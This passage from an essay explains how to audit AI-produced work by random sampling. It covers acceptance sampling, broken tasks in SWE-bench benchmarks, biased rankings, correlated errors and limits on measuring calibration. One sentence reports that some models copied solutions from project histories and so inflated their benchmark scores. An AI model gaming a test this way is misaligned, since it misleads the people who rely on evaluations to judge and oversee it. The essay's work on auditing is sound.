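A random sample will probably turn up the model's misreadings even if they all fall on one kind of file, as long as there are enough of them to matter and the checker recognizes them. The outcomes are suitable for sampling because an error in one does not affect the others.

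The list of files also needs a full check, because a sample of the files the model used cannot show which ones it left out. The hospital should therefore supply a complete list before the analysis begins. Inconsistent screening in the DebunkBot study caused a similar problem, because it affected who was in the data.

Some figures on how often shared steps go wrong when people do the work come from SCORE, a large project that rechecks published research in the social and behavioural sciences (The New York Times, 2026). Its members reran the code from 143 papers on the original data. About 9% of the results were completely different from the published ones, and another 14% were only roughly the same. For each of 100 papers, at least five teams analysed the original data in their own way. Their analyses roughly matched the original result in about 57% of cases and matched it precisely in about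 a third.

These are a baseline for AI-run analyses, whose error rate could be higher or lower. They suggest that the code and the choice of method need more attention than someone sampling data points would give them. Rerunning the code takes little effort and catches papers whose numbers do not come from the code they supply, but it does not catch a mistake in the code, such as the one in Chang's program, which would have produced the same inverted map every time.

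A second, separately written analysis is more likely to expose such a mistake. But two AI-written analyses may contain the same mistake, as the AI-written missile-interceptor programs did, particularly if both models worked from the same flawed definition. If the analyses give different results, at least one is wrong or depends on a choice that affects the result.

Another easy test is to run the code on invented data with a known answer. If every invented patient on the placebo has a heart attack and nobody on the drug does, code that reports the drug as harmful has swapped the groups.

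## Batches of tasks: when the claim is a rate or a ranking

Much of the work people give to AI models consists entirely of separate pieces, such as photo labels, translations, document reviews and small code changes. Someone who orders 10,000 translations mainly wants to know how many are wrong. Manufacturers had the same question about their products long before AI.

### Accepting or refusing a whole batch

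In *acceptance sampling*, an inspector checks a random sample to decide whether to accept or reject the whole batch. According to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, the US military used it for bullets in the Second World War because testing every bullet would have left none to ship. With translations, the reason to sample is that checking each one takes the time of someone who knows both languages.

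The inspector first decides what counts as a defect, what share of defects is too high, and how many defects the sample may contain. In ASTM standards, the *consumer's risk* is the chance of accepting a batch with exactly the share of defects the buyer wants to keep out. It corresponds to the risk limit of an election audit. After a bad sample, a buyer can send the batch back, but election officials have to continue towards a full count.

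The definition of a defect can matter more than the size of the sample. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), software maintainers decided whether they would accept AI-written code changes. Their acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below an automatic grader's pass rate, even after METR adjusted for the fact that maintainers also reject some human-written changes.

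### Two claims about 722 manuscripts

OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, and experts could test the claim that at most 5% of them contain a fatal error by checking a random sample. Five per cent of 722 is 36.1, so the claim is false only if at least 37 manuscripts contain such an error. With N = 722 and m = 37, the formula for ballots gives a sample of 55. If experts check 55 random manuscripts in full and find no fatal errors, the claim passes at a 5% risk limit. Other claims about the same batch need very different sample sizes.

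| Claim about fatal errors | Bad manuscripts that would make it false | Random manuscripts to check |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10% contain one | 73 | 28 |
| At most 5% contain one | 37 | 55 |
| At most 1% contain one | 8 | 225 |
| None contains one | 1 | 686 |

The last claim is false for the original release, because one sign error ruined three manuscripts. But the other claims are of little use to a mathematician who wants to build on one manuscript. Even if 5% of manuscripts are bad, that one could be among them, so the mathematician has to check it and everything it relies on.

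A batch can also fail the test even when the claim is true. If 14 manuscripts, or about 2%, contain a fatal error, a sample of 55 misses all of them only about one time in three. An inspector who allows one bad manuscript in the sample has to check 87, and the same batch then passes about half the time. The inspector has to choose a plan before drawing the sample, because starting with 55 and switching to the second plan after finding an error gives a bad batch two chances to pass.

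We also can't learn much about the model that wrote the manuscripts from the sample, because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough. Andrew Sutherland wants it to also release the problems the model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands, according to Infobae.

All these numbers assume that the checkers recognize every bad manuscript. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested several AI reviewers on them. The best reviewer caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. If a checker caught 71% of the bad manuscripts, the sample for the 5% claim would have to grow from 55 to about 78. That is practical, but a larger sample makes up for the checker's misses only if they are random. In Litvak's test, every reviewer missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had made by deleting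 information.

Human checkers miss mistakes too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) presents formal statements of the main theorems of 50 papers, which people translated by hand and reviewed. AI models then found mistakes in the translations for 11 of the papers.

### How people sample AI work now

In practice, samples are often too small for the claims based on them. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), an AI model extracted details from clinical trial plans, and two experts checked 24 randomly chosen details and confirmed them all. If the full set is large, a clean sample of that size supports only the claim that at most about 12% of the details are wrong. The experts also checked the 40 details in which the model had the least confidence, and confirmed 35. The paper estimates that the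 method is about as accurate as two people doing all the work independently. That may be true, but 24 random checks are too few to show it.

*LLM_annotate* (2026) describes a software package that uses an AI model to label the behaviour of characters in novels. By default, a person judges 100 random labels. In the paper's example, a researcher rated 95 of them completely correct, so the share of all labels that are completely correct probably lies between 89% and 98%. This review can't detect behaviour the model failed to label, because the sample is drawn only from existing labels.

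### A lead of 40 tasks

Rankings of AI models also depend on batches of tasks. SWE-bench Pro, a widely used programming benchmark, has 731 public tasks taken from real software projects. A model reads a description of a bug or a missing feature and changes the code, and tests then check whether the change works.

Suppose that model A passes 40 more tasks than model B. On any one task, the tests can be wrong about both models, passing A's bad solution and failing B's good one. Such a task adds two to A's lead, as does a ballot for one candidate that a machine counts for the other, so the tests must be wrong on at least 20 tasks to account for the whole lead. If a checker examines both models' solutions to 101 random tasks and finds every verdict right, that rules out errors on 20 or more tasks at a 5% risk limit.

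Real leads are often much smaller. On an early leaderboard in Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, the top two systems scored 43.72% and 42.70%, a difference of about seven tasks. Four wrong tasks could erase that lead, and ruling them out would require checking about 385 tasks, more than half of the benchmark.

### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro

A sample of 101 tasks would almost certainly have included broken ones. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, which were then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks. In the other, five software engineers judged every flagged task and found 249 broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter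 had passed.

Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, so they rejected good solutions. Others hardly tested the new feature, so an incomplete solution could pass.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro only in February, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). For that article, it had audited 138 of the 500 tasks in an older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and found flaws in at least 82 of those 138 (59.4%). It had picked tasks that models often failed, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark.

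*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported on 100 random tasks from the new benchmark the day after OpenAI recommended it. One task came from a program that had mistakenly treated the condition "is not one of" as "is one of". The project later fixed this, but the benchmark used the tests from before the fix, so a correct solution would fail. The random sample was enough to reveal serious problems five months before OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

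*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) has since reported a check of the whole benchmark. AI agents searched for defects, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging what the agents had flagged. They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the original 731. This count includes milder defects than OpenAI's count did. The engineers' hours equal about ten working weeks for one person, so the full check cost little compared with what companies spend on the models they test this way.

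### Why the errors have to lean one way

A lead of 40 may still be meaningful with about 219 broken tasks, far more than 20, depending on which model the errors favour. If a test rejects every solution, both models fail the task and the gap between them stays the same.

Suppose instead that each broken task passes or fails each model by a separate coin toss. The lucky and unlucky results mostly cancel out. Over 219 tasks, their typical effect on the gap is √(219 × 0.5), or about 10 tasks. They would give A an extra 40 less than once in 10,000 times, but an extra seven or more about one time in four. If the errors all favor A, however, 20 broken tasks can create a lead of 40, because each task that wrongly passes A and wrongly fails B moves the gap by two.

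Errors can be biased in this way without anyone intending it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. Such copying can only raise a model's score. A test that requires a name the task doesn't mention may also favour a model that saw the project's code in training.

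Picking the top-scoring model also biases its score upward, because luck helps decide which model comes first. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) randomly split the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified into two halves 200 times. On average, the model that came first on one half scored 1.96 percentage points lower on the other.

Rankings can change when tests wrongly accept more solutions from some systems than from others. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026), stricter tests rejected between 10.8% and 23.2% of each system's passing solutions on SWE-bench Verified. If two systems had both passed 400 tasks, one could lose 43 of them and the other 93, which would turn a tie into a gap of 50. The largest gap between neighbours in the top ten was seven tasks. An earlier correction, in *UTBoost* (2025), lowered the first-placed system's score from 55% to 53.6% and the second's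 from 54.2% to 53.6%, leaving them tied.

In a milder example from image recognition, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that correcting wrong labels in a set of difficult photos left about 95% of the pairs of models ranked in the same order.

Even when a benchmark can't support an exact ranking, it can often support a weaker claim. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking* recommends sorting systems into tiers, where the tasks cannot distinguish between systems in the same tier. Among the best 30 systems, the top tier shrank from 23 to five after the stricter tests. A claim that a system belongs in the top tier can still be correct despite errors that would reverse first and second place.

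### One item that carries most of the harm

A rate counts every unit equally. Suppose a company has 1,000 translated contracts worth $100 million in total, with one worth $40 million and the others about $60,000 each. The company wants to be sure that mistranslated contracts make up at most 5% of the total value. A mistake in the large contract alone would make this claim false, but a random sample of 59 contracts has only a 5.9% chance of including it.

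The remedy is to draw dollars at random instead of contracts, and to read the contract that each dollar belongs to. Each draw then has a 40% chance of picking the large contract. If mistranslated contracts hold more than 5% of the value, however it is spread, the chance that 59 draws all miss them is less than 5%. The margin is now $5 million out of $100 million instead of one contract out of 1,000. This follows the principle of inspecting more where the thing inspected matters more, which Harold Dodge, a founder of acceptance sampling, stated in 1942 and NIST quotes.

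A checker who also wants the plain error rate has to correct for the unequal sampling. For *ES-Trace* (2026), people checked 230 of an AI model's judgments about company documents, sampling some kinds more heavily than others, and weighted each judgment by the inverse of its chance of selection. If a checker reads half of the important documents and a twentieth of the rest, each error found in an important document counts as 2 errors, and each error found in the rest counts as 20.

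Weighting by value works only if the checker knows in advance where the harm could be. A contract worth $60,000 may contain a clause that exposes the company to unlimited damages. If one such clause could ruin the company, it needs to establish that *no* contract contains one, and the margin for that claim is one again.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes something similar for AI companies. Independent auditors would pick important pieces of AI-written research and question the people responsible, without AI assistance, to see whether they understand the work. Repeated failures would show that a team has lost track of what its models are doing. But because the auditors would pick pieces for their importance, they could not estimate a failure rate for all the research. They could also easily miss a single dangerous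 piece.

### Errors with a common source

If an AI translator has learned the wrong German word for "liability", it will mistranslate every contract that uses the word, which can push a whole batch over the 5% limit. A random sample of contracts still gives the promised protection, because the formula holds wherever the errors are, and the sample will easily catch a widespread mistake. But any forecast that treats the errors as independent fails. A clean batch of rental agreements gives no evidence about a later batch of insurance policies in which the word appears on every page.

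Sampling related manuscripts together is a common shortcut, but it is less reliable when their errors share a cause. OpenAI's manuscripts come in groups of related results, about two to a group, and a specialist who has understood one manuscript will find the next one in the group easier. Suppose every group has exactly two, and the checkers draw 28 groups and read all 56 manuscripts. If fatal errors always ruin both members of a group, the 37 bad manuscripts that would make the 5% claim false can all lie in 19 of the 361 groups. The sample then misses all of them 21% of the time instead of 5%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 52 groups, or 104 manuscripts.

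The problem is worse when later tasks build on earlier ones. Suppose a sample shows that an AI agent gets at most 5% of its steps wrong. If a job needs ten correct steps in a row, and each step independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, the job fails about 40% of the time. A buyer of finished jobs should therefore sample whole jobs rather than single steps. Even this may not be enough for code, because two changes that each work alone can fail together.

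### When errors are too rare to measure

By the Rule of Three, supporting a claim of at most one error in 1,000 outputs requires checking about 3,000 random outputs and finding no errors. A buyer learns little from a sample of 500, because it would contain no errors 61% of the time even if the rate were exactly one in 1,000.

Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, proves a harsher limit for a related quantity. A model is well *calibrated* if 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level of confidence. The *calibration error* is the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy. Let ε be the share of answers the model gets wrong, m the number of answers that somebody has compared with the truth, and L the fastest rate at which the gap can change as the stated confidence changes. By Wang's theorem, the smallest error that any method can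 guarantee in estimating the calibration error from random answers is roughly

(Lε / m)^(1/3),

leaving out a constant and a logarithmic factor.

This limit falls as the model improves, but more slowly than ε does. An estimate that may be off by one percentage point is useful for a model that is wrong 20% of the time but nearly useless for one that is wrong 1% of the time. For the estimate to be accurate to within ε, m must be about L/ε², so a model with a tenth of the errors needs a hundred times as many checked answers. With fewer than about 1/ε checked answers, no method can detect a calibration error of size ε, because the sample will often contain no wrong answers.

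An auditor who chooses which levels of confidence to test can reduce the requirement to about 1/ε. A chain of models that pass their results along can require much more checking. With L = 2, Wang estimates that a ten-step chain requires 1,024 times as much checking as a single step, though this assumes that every step magnifies the gap as much as L allows.

The theorem assumes that the gap changes smoothly with confidence, and its lower limit also assumes that many of the stated confidences are close to the model's actual accuracy. Wang also argues that an AI judge that sees only questions and answers cannot measure calibration, however capable it is. This claim seems too strong, because a judge that can solve the questions can tell which answers are wrong.

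The theorem is about calibration, which is harder to measure than the share of wrong answers. Wang calculates that a test of 14,042 exam questions, given to a model that gets 16% of them wrong, can detect differences of 0.6 percentage points in accuracy, but only differences of 2.8 points in calibration. Wang's summary that "better models are harder to audit" therefore does not apply to a fixed claim such as "at most 5% are wrong". A better model is more likely to pass a check of that claim, because more of its sampled answers are correct. Checking takes more work only if buyers demand a lower error rate each time the models improve.
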